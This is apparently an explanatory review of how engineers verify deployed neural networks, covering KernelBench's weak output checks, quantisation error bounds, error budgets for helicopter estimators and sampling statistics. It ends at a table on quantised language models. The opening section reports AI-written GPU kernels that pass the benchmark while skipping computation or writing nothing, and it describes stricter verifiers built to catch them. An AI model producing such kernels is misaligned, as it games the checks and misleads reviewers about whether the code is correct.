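Language models can now write GPU kernels faster than people can review them. The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has a model replace PyTorch operations with faster kernels and checks that their outputs match PyTorch's within atol and rtol. A kernel that skips part of the computation is likely to be fast, so it can score well if the check is too weak to catch the omission.

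*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an array of zeros passes on four of the benchmark's first 60 problems in BF16, where both tolerances are 0.01. One is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row must sum to 1, so a typical output is only about 0.0000025.

Two AI-written kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments benefited from this. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. It passed with a speed-up of 1.741, and they treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283, which made them suspicious because the hardware could not move the data that fast.

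Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench problems and retry until each passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels, for ELU and hardtanh, were empty. The researchers attribute this to the tests' tolerance, but these operations do not usually produce outputs near zero. The empty kernels may instead have passed because the output memory still held the reference's answer.

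Many kernels that pass a correctness check may still be wrong. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of 2,638 AI-written kernels, but a stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Of the rejected kernels, 958 failed a test that involves no tolerance, so the amount of rounding allowed does not explain all of the disagreement. Only 14 kernels failed KernelBench's check and passed the stricter one.

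The choice of tolerance can also change whether one model appears better than another. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the simplest problems with a tolerance of 0.001 and 83% with 0.0001, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83% with either. Some correct kernels fail at the stricter tolerance only because they add numbers in a different order.

KernelBench's weaknesses have been known for some time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that the evaluation organisation METR removed 43 tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark. METR's criteria included the range of a task's outputs.

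Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the size of the whole error by the size of the whole correct output and requiring a result below 2%. An array of zeros has an error of 100% on this measure, however small the correct outputs are. Agarwal and colleagues also check how much of the output a kernel has written, and test known properties such as softmax rows summing to 1.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) instead scales the tolerance to the length of the sums in a kernel. When its developers corrupted correct double-precision outputs in 17 ways, the check accepted up to 2.1% of the wrong outputs in one setting and 7.0% in another.

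Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for each output from the input, the number formats and the points at which the kernel rounds. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. Its normal limits rely on rounding errors averaging out to zero, which they may not do on structured inputs such as arrays of identical numbers. A second mode uses wider, worst-case limits that don't depend on this. Both modes cover one kernel call on one input, so engineers would still need to work out how later layers enlarge the difference.

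## Bounding how far a quantised network departs from its source

Most of the compiler proofs described above show that two programs compute the same real-number formula. Quantisation changes that formula by replacing the trained weights with rounded ones. Engineers therefore cannot prove the two networks equal and have to work out how far apart their outputs can be.

### Rounding one neuron

A quantised network stores a number x as a small integer,

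q = clamp(round(x / s) + z),

and recovers an approximation of x as s(q − z). Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, call s the scale factor and z the zero-point. The scale factor is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero-point shifts the range they cover. The clamp replaces any result outside the integer format with the format's nearest limit.

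With INT8, s = 0.1 and z = 0, the recovered values run from −12.8 to 12.7. Setting z = −128 moves the range to 0 to 25.5, which suits ReLU outputs because they are never negative. The error is at most s/2 for numbers inside the range but has no limit for numbers outside it. For example, with z = 0, the number 20 becomes 12.7.

Take a neuron with weights 0.73 and −0.41. With s = 0.1, the stored integers are 7 and −4, so the weights become 0.7 and −0.4. For the input (1, 1.76), the two versions compute

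0.73 × 1 − 0.41 × 1.76 = 0.0084

0.7 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.76 = −0.004.

ReLU turns the quantised neuron's negative sum into zero. The output differs from the source neuron's by only 0.0084, but unlike the source neuron, the quantised one does not respond to small changes in its input. If the program also rounds the inputs, 1.76 becomes 1.8 and the sum falls to −0.02.

Rounding errors can add up in longer sums. If LeNet-5's first linear operator had inputs between 0 and 1 and its weights were rounded to multiples of 0.01, each of its 400-term sums could shift by up to 400 × 0.005 = 2. The actual shift is usually far smaller because some weights round up and others round down.

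### Which network counts as the source

A quantised program can match another quantised program bit for bit, but not the floating-point network, so engineers have to decide whether to treat the quantised or the floating-point network as the source.

If developers choose the floating-point network, they can keep their existing evidence, but they need a bound e on the difference and enough margin to absorb it. Choosing the quantised network removes the need for a bound, but they have to gather the evidence again. Rerunning a recorded test set on a desktop computer is usually easier than proving a useful bound, so the quantised network is the better choice when the test data are still available. A bound is worth the effort when the evidence is hard to repeat, such as flight trials with the floating-point network.

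A quantised network can serve as the source only if its description is complete. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) defines each hidden layer as four steps: add up the integer products and a constant, multiply by a power of two, round, and clamp the result between 0 and the largest representable integer. It specifies rounding to the nearest integer but not how to round ties, which an exact match requires. Debbas and colleagues round ties to the even integer.

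Clamping at 0 has the same effect as ReLU, but the quantised network also has an upper limit that the source network lacks. In Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit networks, a hidden value cannot exceed 255/64, or about 3.98, even if the source network computes 10.

### Why verifiers track the difference

Zhang and colleagues' tool, QEBVerif, tries to prove that the outputs of the quantised and floating-point networks stay within a chosen tolerance of each other across a small region of inputs. The user picks a quantised input and a radius r, and the region contains every input whose integers each lie within r steps of the corresponding integers in the chosen input. The floating-point network receives the same rounded inputs, so the bound leaves out the error from rounding sensor readings. Engineers who tested the source network on unrounded readings have to account for that error separately.

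One way to find a bound is to work out the range of each network's output and subtract. Suppose a neuron has a single input x between 0 and 10, with weight 0.73 in the source and 0.70 in the quantised network. The outputs lie in [0, 7.3] and [0, 7.0], so subtracting the ranges gives

[0 − 7.0, 7.3 − 0] = [−7.0, 7.3].

This range is far too wide, because its endpoints require x to be 0 in one network and 10 in the other. The actual difference is 0.73x − 0.70x = 0.03x, which lies in [0, 0.3].

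A verifier can track the difference directly through every layer. Let w and x be a weight and its input in the source, and ŵ and x̂ the corresponding values in the quantised network. Then

wx − ŵx̂ = ŵ(x − x̂) + (w − ŵ)x.

The term ŵ(x − x̂) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (w − ŵ)x adds the new difference from this layer's weight. If the next weight in the example is 0.52 in the source and 0.5 in the quantised network, the result is

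0.5 × [0, 0.3] + 0.02 × [0, 7.3] = [0, 0.296].

Subtracting separate ranges would give [−3.5, 3.796]. If the network also rounds its hidden values, the verifier widens the range at every neuron by half a step in each direction.

ReLU complicates the calculation because the two versions of a neuron may not switch on together. The difference passes through unchanged if both are always on and becomes zero if both are always off. In the worked neuron, the source is on and the quantised version is off, so the difference shrinks from 0.0124 to 0.0084. When a neuron could be either on or off within the region, the verifier often has to use a range wider than necessary. Two ordinary ReLUs have nine combinations, and Teuber and colleagues handle six of them without further approximation. The upper clamp raises the number of combinations to 18.

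*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a network with an identical copy of itself as a simple check. Tracking the difference between the two directly gives exactly [0, 0], while analysing each network separately accumulates error and gives a wider range.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach for pairs of networks in their tool ReluDiff, and their later tool NeuroDiff tightened the ranges. When the range is too wide to prove the tolerance, the tools split the input region and try again on each part. Both networks must have the same layout. The tools can handle rounded weights but not rounded hidden values, so they don't apply to chips that calculate entirely in integers. Zhang and colleagues mention Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers.

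A bound that ignores the rounding of hidden values can be too small. In a toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues found a maximum error of about 0.044 when only the weights were rounded and 0.067 when everything was rounded.

### Exact answers from a solver

Range calculations can prove a tolerance, but a failed proof may only mean that the ranges were too wide. To get a definite answer, a verifier can describe both networks as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a and output y, the inequalities are

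y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Mv and y ≤ a + M(1 − v),

where v is either 0 or 1 and M is a very large number. If v = 1, they force y = a, and if v = 0, they force y = 0. A rounded value becomes a whole-number variable that must lie within 0.5 of the unrounded one. The solver then searches for an input in the region for which the outputs differ by at least the tolerance. If it proves that none exists, the tolerance holds.

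Comparing two networks is difficult because their neurons have so many possible on/off patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the problem is coNP-complete, as noted earlier. Teuber and colleagues point out that this makes it as hard in the worst case as the standard problem of verifying a single network. This holds even if the two networks are nearly identical.

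QEBVerif first tracks the difference, which settles many cases quickly, and calls the solver only for the cases that remain. The ranges from the first stage also help the solver, because they show which neurons are always on or off. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,700 combinations of network, input region and tolerance, with a limit of one hour each. The first stage alone proved 60% of them, and adding the solver settled 86%. Giving the solver the ranges of the differences inside the networks raised this to 89%.

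Both stages treat the source as a real-number function, so the bounds do not cover its floating-point rounding. That rounding is usually tiny compared with the quantisation error, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that ignoring it can make a proof false.

### How useful the bounds are

Zhang and colleagues measured the first stage on five networks that read handwritten digits. They chose 30 images, allowed every pixel to change by up to 3 grey levels, and tried to prove tolerances of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the score of the predicted class. The table gives the results for 8-bit networks. "Width" is the average size of the range the tool computed for the difference.

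| Hidden layers | Parameters | Width, separate analysis | Width, difference tracked | Proved out of 150, separate | Proved out of 150, tracked | Time per task, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 79,500 | 7.95 | 1.02 | 64 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 0 | 108 | 2.8 s |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 0 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 1 | 128 | 21 s |
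| 4 × 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 0 | 27 | 274 s |

Depth reduced the success rate more than size did. The tool proved more tolerances for the network with two layers of 512 neurons than for the one with three layers of 100, even though the first has almost seven times as many parameters. Each extra layer can enlarge the differences passed to it, as well as any overestimate of their ranges.

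Even a proved tolerance may be too loose to guarantee that the classification stays the same. Under the margin rule, a tolerance of 1 guarantees the top class only if its score leads by more than 2, and a tolerance of 8 requires a lead of more than 16. The rule also requires a bound on every class's score. These experiments bounded only the predicted class's score, so another class's score could still have risen enough to overtake it.

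Results for one ACAS Xu network depended heavily on region size and the number of bits. With 8 bits and a radius of 3, tracking the difference proved 24 of 25 tolerances with an average width of 0.01, while separate analysis proved none. With a radius of 26, about a tenth of the input scale, tracking proved only five and the average width rose to 210. With 4 bits and a radius of 3, the more elaborate version of tracking proved none and separate analysis proved 15. At 4 bits, half a quantisation step is 0.125, and the tool adds that error at every neuron and carries it through six hidden layers.

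Engineers may not need a verifier for a network as small as ACAS Xu. It has five inputs, so a region of radius 3 contains at most 7⁵ = 16,807 quantised inputs, and a desktop computer can run both networks on all of them in moments. The result would be exact and would include the floating-point rounding that the verifier leaves out. Even the full grid of 256⁵ inputs, about 1.1 trillion, requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ multiplications per network, which a GPU performing 10¹³ per second could finish in under half an hour. Exhaustive testing works only if the deployed system also rounds its inputs to 8 bits. It is impossible for the digit images, where a region of radius 3 can contain more than 10⁶⁶² inputs.

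### Later methods

Analysing the two networks separately can give a tighter bound than tracking the difference between them. Debbas and colleagues do this, describing the networks' values with *zonotopes* instead of simple ranges. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus several terms, each a coefficient times an unknown between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same unknown, so the analysis preserves the relationship between their values. Debbas and colleagues also treat rounding and clamping as a single step, which adds one unknown per neuron instead of two.

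They compared their method with QEBVerif's first stage on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. With a radius of 3, their tighter version, which adds linear constraints on the unknowns, gave ranges with an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for QEBVerif. With a radius of 26, QEBVerif's ranges were narrower, averaging 435 compared with 706. The tighter version took 0.38 seconds on average and QEBVerif took 0.56. A simpler version took only 0.002 seconds but gave wider ranges.

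The zonotope method's advantage at small radii came mainly from coarse quantisation. With a radius of 6, its width was 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but at 10 bits QEBVerif was slightly better, at 2.8 compared with 3.7. With a radius of 19, using more bits hardly changed the zonotope widths, which suggests that they came mostly from the approximations made for each network and little from quantisation. Widths in the hundreds are too large to support a safety argument with either method. Xiang and Shao's safety proofs for ACAS Xu networks, although they used different substitutes and regions, already failed at a tolerance of 0.0369.

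A verifier can reduce these approximations by splitting a problem into easier cases. It may halve the input region, or consider a neuron's on and off states separately. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead split on whether the difference between two paired neurons is positive or negative. Of 817 problems, this solved more than splitting on single neurons did. The tests compared two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, so how much the method helps with a source network and its quantised version remains to be shown.

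Teuber and colleagues changed the property to be proved. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks differences with zonotopes, and on pruned networks (networks with some weights removed) it was typically over 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier. The confidence-based property mentioned earlier requires the top classes to agree only where the source's softmax score for its chosen class is at least δ. Every other class then scores at most 1 − δ, so before softmax the chosen class leads by at least

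ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.99, the lead is at least 4.6. By the margin rule, any tolerance below 2.29 on all the scores therefore preserves every decision the source makes with 99% confidence. Proving this property is still coNP-hard, and the property does not cover less confident decisions. Its usefulness also depends on the source's confidence being meaningful, since a network can be confidently wrong.

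Another option is to allow some exceptions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) calculates a region in which the outputs stay within the tolerance for at least a stated share of inputs. Its regions are larger than those from an earlier method, which considers only the possible range of the difference between a network and its compressed version, because it also takes into account that this difference usually varies little. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons and a required share of 99.99%, the average radius rose from 0.012 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 3 to 4 grey levels.

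The method also works for pruned networks, because it puts zeros in place of the removed neurons. The stated share refers to inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, such as a uniform one, with each input value varying independently. Neighbouring pixels in a camera image do not vary independently, so 99.99% of this region may not correspond to 99.99% of camera images. The exceptions could also be concentrated in one kind of situation.

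### Verifying the quantised network directly

Engineers who treat the quantised network as the source can try to prove its safety properties without comparing it with another network. Early verifiers handled networks with 1-bit weights by turning them into logical formulas. Giacobbe and colleagues built the first verifier for networks that use several bits per number. It represents each number as a string of bits, so its analysis includes the same rounding and clamping that the hardware performs. According to Zhang and colleagues, later methods based on integer programming outperform this approach. Debbas and colleagues still describe the exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

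Verifying the quantised network directly needs no margin for its difference from the source network, and the proof can cover the arithmetic that the deployed program performs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as a possible route to proofs that hold for deployed networks.

However, it only works for requirements that someone can write as a formula. Engineers can write a formula that forbids ACAS Xu from advising a turn towards a nearby aircraft, but nobody has a formula for which images show a handwritten 7. For such tasks, verifiers usually check *robustness*, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change the class the network assigns. A robust classifier can still be wrong, so engineers also need test results from the quantised network.

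### More bits do not always mean more robustness

Using more bits reduces the maximum rounding error of each weight, so we might expect robustness to improve steadily. When Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of their smallest digit classifier on 90 input regions, the 8-bit version was more robust and usually had much smaller quantisation errors. They suspect a general link between fewer bits and less robustness, but they compared only two settings.

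The neuron from the start of this section shows that the link can fail. Suppose the sign of its sum determines the class, its first input is always 1, and its second input can be anything from 1.45 to 1.75. The class changes where the sum is zero, which happens when the second input equals the first weight divided by the absolute value of the second weight. The neuron is robust if that point lies outside the second input's range.

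| Step between weights | Weights | Class changes at | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75, −0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 1/8 | 0.75, −0.375 | 2 | Yes |
| 1/16 | 0.75, −0.4375 | 1.714 | No |
| 1/32 | 0.71875, −0.40625 | 1.769 | Yes |
| Source | 0.73, −0.41 | 1.780 | Yes |

Each row uses one more bit than the row above, yet robustness appears, disappears and returns. Each extra bit halves the limit on each weight's error, but the errors can move the boundary in either direction. From 1/8 to 1/16, the first weight stays the same while the second changes from too small to too large. With enough bits, the boundary stays close to the source network's.

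Accuracy can also rise and fall as the number of bits increases. Zhang and colleagues' largest digit classifier scored 97.71% at 4 bits, 98.05% at 6, 98.01% at 8 and 98.04% at 10, while the source network scored 97.97%. A proof or test at 8 bits therefore does not automatically apply at 10, and engineers who change the number of bits need to repeat it.

### The largest networks so far

Zhang and colleagues' classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons is still the largest network in these studies with a guaranteed bound on its full quantisation error. It has 4,890 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and about four million parameters. Each attempt took around five minutes, and about four in five failed at 8 bits. The exact solver stage has handled networks with up to two layers of 512 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the largest network, to save time. In November 2026,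 Debbas and colleagues still described QEBVerif as the state of the art, and they experimented on networks with 300 hidden neurons.

Many control networks, such as ACAS Xu, fall within these sizes, but the bounds hold only for small regions around chosen inputs. Covering a whole operating range would take a very large number of regions, or much looser bounds. A language model with seven billion weights is about 1,800 times as large as the biggest of these classifiers, and it uses operators, such as attention, that these tools do not support. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests for quantised language models.

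## Error budgets: carrying test results over to the deployed model

Even without a proved bound, engineers can measure how far the deployed model's outputs differ from the source model's, then check whether the source model passed its tests by a wide enough margin to allow for the difference. Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA published a procedure for this in 2025. It aims only for performance-level equivalence, as an alternative to bit-exact replication, which they consider a hard constraint on development.

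### From a requirement to a tolerance

The procedure starts from a requirement R on a score. For example, the helicopter-weight estimator's mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimate and the true value, must be at most 0.07. The source model's MAE on the test set was 0.053, which leaves an *error budget*, g, of 0.017. Engineers then look for the largest tolerance e that fits this budget, so that the deployed model still meets R if each of its outputs is within e of the source model's output.

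For test input i, let d_i be the source model's error (its output minus the true value) and c_i the change that deployment adds (the deployed output minus the source output). The deployed model's error is d_i + c_i, and

|d_i + c_i| ≤ |d_i| + |c_i| ≤ |d_i| + e.

The maximum error therefore rises by at most e. Averaging over the test inputs gives the same result for MAE:

MAE of f2 ≤ MAE of f1 + average of |c_i| ≤ MAE of f1 + e.

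For both scores, e can be at most g unless engineers know more about the changes, because deployment might push every estimate further from the truth by exactly e.

The weight estimator has eight requirements. Each gives a tolerance, and the strictest one, e, applies. Engineers write e into the model description, and whoever implements the network then has to show that its outputs stay within e of the source model's. Because this check only compares the two models' outputs, the implementers can also use flights for which nobody knows the helicopter's real weight.

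If the implementers can run the whole labelled test set on the target hardware, they can compute the deployed model's scores directly. This is more exact, and a model that fails the tolerance may still pass, because e allows for the worst possible pattern of changes. The tolerance is useful mainly when the implementers lack the true values or want to compare the programs on many more inputs.

### Classifiers and object detectors

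No simple formula gives the tolerance e for a required top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class gets the highest score). By the margin rule, an image is certain to stay correct only if the correct class leads by more than 2e. Valot, Fabre and colleagues compute the worst-case accuracy for several values of e, store the results in a lookup table and interpolate to find the tolerance for the required accuracy.

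Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right and must get at least 940 right. The table might look like this.

| Tolerance e | Correct images with a lead above 2e | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 95.0% |
| 0.01 | 946 | 94.6% |
| 0.02 | 941 | 94.1% |
| 0.03 | 925 | 92.5% |

For 94%, only a tolerance of 0.02 is certain to be safe. Interpolation gives about 0.0206, but accuracy falls in steps, and several images might have leads just above 0.04. Sorting the leads removes the need to interpolate. The classifier can misclassify ten more images, so e must stay below half the eleventh-smallest lead among those it now classifies correctly.

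A similar calculation works with probabilities. *Early-exit* networks stop at an intermediate layer once their confidence reaches a threshold. *Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on the probability that quantisation changes the decision to stop. The bound is the probability that the confidence was within a chosen tolerance of the threshold, plus the probability that quantisation moved it by more than that tolerance. Similarly, the share of images whose predicted class changes is at most the share whose top two scores are within 2e of each other, plus the share for which some score moves by more than e. Engineers can estimate these last two shares without knowing the correct classes.

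An object detector's score depends on how well each predicted box overlaps the true one, usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Valot, Fabre and colleagues shift the corners of the predicted box by e in the least favourable direction and build another lookup table. For example, if the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is 9 by 9 from the same starting corner, the overlap is 0.81. Moving the opposite corner inwards by half a pixel in each direction reduces it to 8.5²/100 ≈ 0.72. If a correct detection requires an overlap of at least 0.75, this box no longer counts. The derivation assumes that e is smaller than the source model's own error at the corner, so it does not cover boxes that the source model places almost perfectly.

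### Results for two helicopter networks

The experiments tested only regression networks. The 2025 weight estimator takes as input 20 flight parameters at 16 points in time and has three LSTM operators followed by a linear one. The load estimator is the small Keras network described earlier. The test sets contained 4,288 and 2,000 samples.

For both networks, the strictest tolerance came from R², which compares the mean squared error (MSE) with the variance V of the true values:

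R² = 1 − MSE / V.

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always returns the average true value scores 0. The weight estimator scored 0.841 against a requirement of 0.83, and the load estimator scored 0.821 against 0.80. Valot, Fabre and colleagues used these margins to calculate tolerances of 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load estimator.

They then ran each network in several number formats. The table shows the largest difference from the source model on the test set and the published verdict. The PowerPC row is for C code run on the NXP T1042 flight processor. The other rows come from a modified ONNX Runtime on an Intel server.

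| Format | Weight estimator (tolerance 0.008) | Load estimator (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.0000006, pass | not reported |
| FP32 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| FP32 on PowerPC | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| FP16 | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| BF16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| INT16 | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14 | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| INT12 | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
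| INT10 | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

On the flight processor, each network's error was less than a ten-thousandth of its tolerance. Code that fails a bit-exact requirement can therefore meet a tolerance requirement by a wide margin.

Two of the published verdicts on the load estimator contradict the stated tolerance of 0.015. BF16 and INT14 differed from the source by 0.01, but the table lists both as rejected. Rounding does not easily explain this, because a difference of 0.015 or more should not appear as 0.01.

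### A mistake in the bound for squared errors

The tolerance for R² depends on how much the MSE can rise. Squaring the deployed model's errors and averaging them gives

MSE of f2 = MSE of f1 + average of c_i² + 2 × average of c_i d_i.

The average of c_i² is at most e². Valot, Fabre and colleagues bound the average of c_i d_i by e × |Bias|, where Bias is the average of the source model's errors d_i. This bound would be correct if deployment changed every output by the same amount, but deployment generally does not do so.

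Suppose there are two test inputs, and the source model's errors are +1 and −1. The bias is 0 and the MSE is 1. If deployment changes the outputs by +e and −e, the errors become 1 + e and −(1 + e), so the new MSE is

(1 + e)² = 1 + 2e + e².

The published bound is only 1 + e², which gives 1.01 for e = 0.1, but the actual MSE is 1.21. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, but a change that makes both larger still raises the MSE.

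A valid bound uses MAE instead, because c_i d_i is never more than e × |d_i|:

MSE of f2 ≤ MSE of f1 + e² + 2e × MAE of f1.

In the example, the MAE is 1 and the bound gives exactly (1 + e)². The published limits for R², error variance and explained variance (a score similar to R²) contain the same mistake, but those for maximum error and MAE are sound.

In their 2026 paper on the redesigned weight estimator, Valot, Fabre and colleagues require identical bits instead of a tolerance, so they neither use the bound nor correct it.

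FP32 rounding is unlikely to consistently push overestimates up and underestimates down, so the MSE will usually rise by much less than the valid bound allows. Quantisation is more likely to increase existing errors. For example, if the source model already underestimates heavy helicopters, clipping the quantised model's highest outputs makes those errors larger.

### Recalculated tolerances

The published scores are enough to recalculate both R² tolerances. The paper does not give V, but it follows from R² and the MSE. For the weight estimator,

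V = 0.005 / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 0.0314.

R² may fall by 0.011, so the MSE may rise by 0.011 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.00035. With the published bound, e is the solution of

e² + 2e × 0.017 = 0.00035,

which is about 0.008, as in the paper. Replacing the bias of 0.017 with the MAE of 0.053 gives about 0.003. The same steps for the load estimator first reproduce the published 0.015 and then also give about 0.003.

| | Weight estimator | Load estimator |
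|---|---|---|
| MSE of the source model | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Size of the bias | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| MAE | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| Allowed rise in MSE | 0.00035 | 0.00023 |
| Tolerance using the bias (published) | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Tolerance using MAE (recalculated) | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The load estimator's tolerance shrinks more because its bias is almost zero, which made the published bound especially optimistic.

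FP32 still passes by a factor of more than 4,000 on both networks. FP16 is now at the limit for the weight estimator, where its largest difference is 0.003. The published scores are rounded, so the true tolerance could be anywhere from about 0.0027 to 0.0037, and FP16 may or may not pass. INT16 and INT14 still pass for the weight estimator.

For the load estimator, FP16 and INT16 still pass at 0.002. BF16 and INT14 fail at 0.01, so the two verdicts that were inconsistent with the published tolerance are consistent with the recalculated one, though this may be a coincidence. A format that fails may still meet the R² requirement, and computing R² from its own outputs would show whether it does on the test set.

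### From the test samples to other inputs

A maximum difference of 0.0000007 on 4,288 samples does not prove that the difference on the next input will stay within the tolerance. Valot, Fabre and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a proof to future work. As an alternative, they suggest stating a maximum probability that the difference exceeds e, and note that this may require samples chosen for the purpose. For small networks and small input regions, the solver-based methods in the previous section could supply a proof.

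Suppose the difference exceeds e for a share p of all inputs in service. The chance that n independent samples contain no such input is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

If engineers find no exceedance in n independent samples, they can be 95% confident that the exceedance rate is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single exceedance raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

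With 4,288 samples the limit is 0.07%, and with 2,000 it is 0.15%. The rule assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

Engineers can also measure first and use the largest difference they find as the tolerance. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) applies a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks to a network's outputs in this way. The probability that at least a share r of future values will be no larger than the largest of n sampled values is at least 1 − rⁿ. For the weight estimator, this would give 95% confidence that the FP32 difference is at most 0.0000007 for at least 99.93% of inputs.

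Higher coverage and confidence require more samples. To cover 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence, Wilks's result requires 6,905. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general formula that requires 12,510. The paper's other method estimates the whole distribution of a network's outputs to within 0.001 and requires about 3.8 million. Engineers who only need to know whether the difference stays within e do not need that many.

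### What the remaining inputs can do to the score

None of these statements limits how large the difference can be on the remaining inputs. Rounding differences will probably be small there too, but a compiler fault like the one in Anthropic's top-k operation can, in rare cases, produce a completely wrong result. An error budget that covers all inputs must allow for such cases.

If all outputs and true values lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' outputs differ by more than the tolerance e on a share p of inputs, each of these inputs can add at most 1 to the absolute error. The MAE therefore rises by at most e + p. With p = 0.0007, the weight estimator's MAE budget of 0.017 leaves 0.0163 for e.

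The R² requirement is much harder to protect. Exceptions can raise the MSE by as much as p = 0.0007, twice the allowed rise of 0.00035. Even if every other output matched perfectly, 4,288 samples without an exceedance would not guarantee the required R² over all inputs. Engineers would need more than about 8,600 samples, and still more to allow for ordinary differences. They may be able to collect that many because the comparison does not need true weights. No number of samples would protect a requirement on the maximum error, because a single exception can break it.

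The argument is simpler for classifiers, because the deployed model's error rate can exceed the source model's by at most the rate at which the two choose different classes. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this idea to carry a guarantee from a simple network to a more complex one by measuring their disagreement on unlabelled data. The same reasoning works for a source model and its compiled version. If the two agree on all 3,000 independent images, engineers can be 95% confident that compilation adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

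The source model's own score is also an estimate from a sample. In the 2026 helicopter project, Valot and colleagues measured an MAE of 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight on 2,110 samples. To estimate the uncertainty in this figure, they used *bootstrapping*: they resampled the recorded errors 10,000 times with replacement and recalculated the score each time. This gave a 99% upper limit of 2.0%, well below the 3.15% they allow for operation. The lower limit for R² was 0.828, compared with a required 0.76. If engineers combine such a limit with a limit on exceedances, the risks of error add up, so two statements with 95% confidence each are guaranteed only 90% confidence together.

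### When samples are not independent

Successive inputs to a flight computer resemble each other, so exceedances may come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers. One is the overall failure rate x, and the other is the chance λ that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without a failure is then

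(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, the probability of seeing no failures is about 5%, as the 3/n rule predicts. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the probability rises to about 74%. A failure-free result is then weak evidence, and engineers would need around 30,000 tests to reach the same confidence.

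Such clusters are likely in aircraft. Turbulence can put a flight control system under growing stress, as Salako and Zhao note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). For a weight estimator, samples from one takeoff would share a load, pilot and weather. Taking one sample per flight would reduce the dependence, but would also reduce n.

Engineers could instead generate artificial inputs, for example by spreading values evenly over the permitted range of each flight parameter. This may reveal differences in conditions that recorded flights seldom reach. However, the 3/n limit would then apply to the artificial inputs, many of which may be combinations of speed, altitude and engine power that no helicopter produces. Engineers still need samples from real flights to state an exceedance rate for service.

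## Language models: equal scores, different answers

Tools that prove bounds on small networks cannot handle a language model with billions of weights, so developers usually compare test scores before and after quantisation. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both times. The individual results could still look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 750 | 50 |
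| Wrong before | 50 | 150 |

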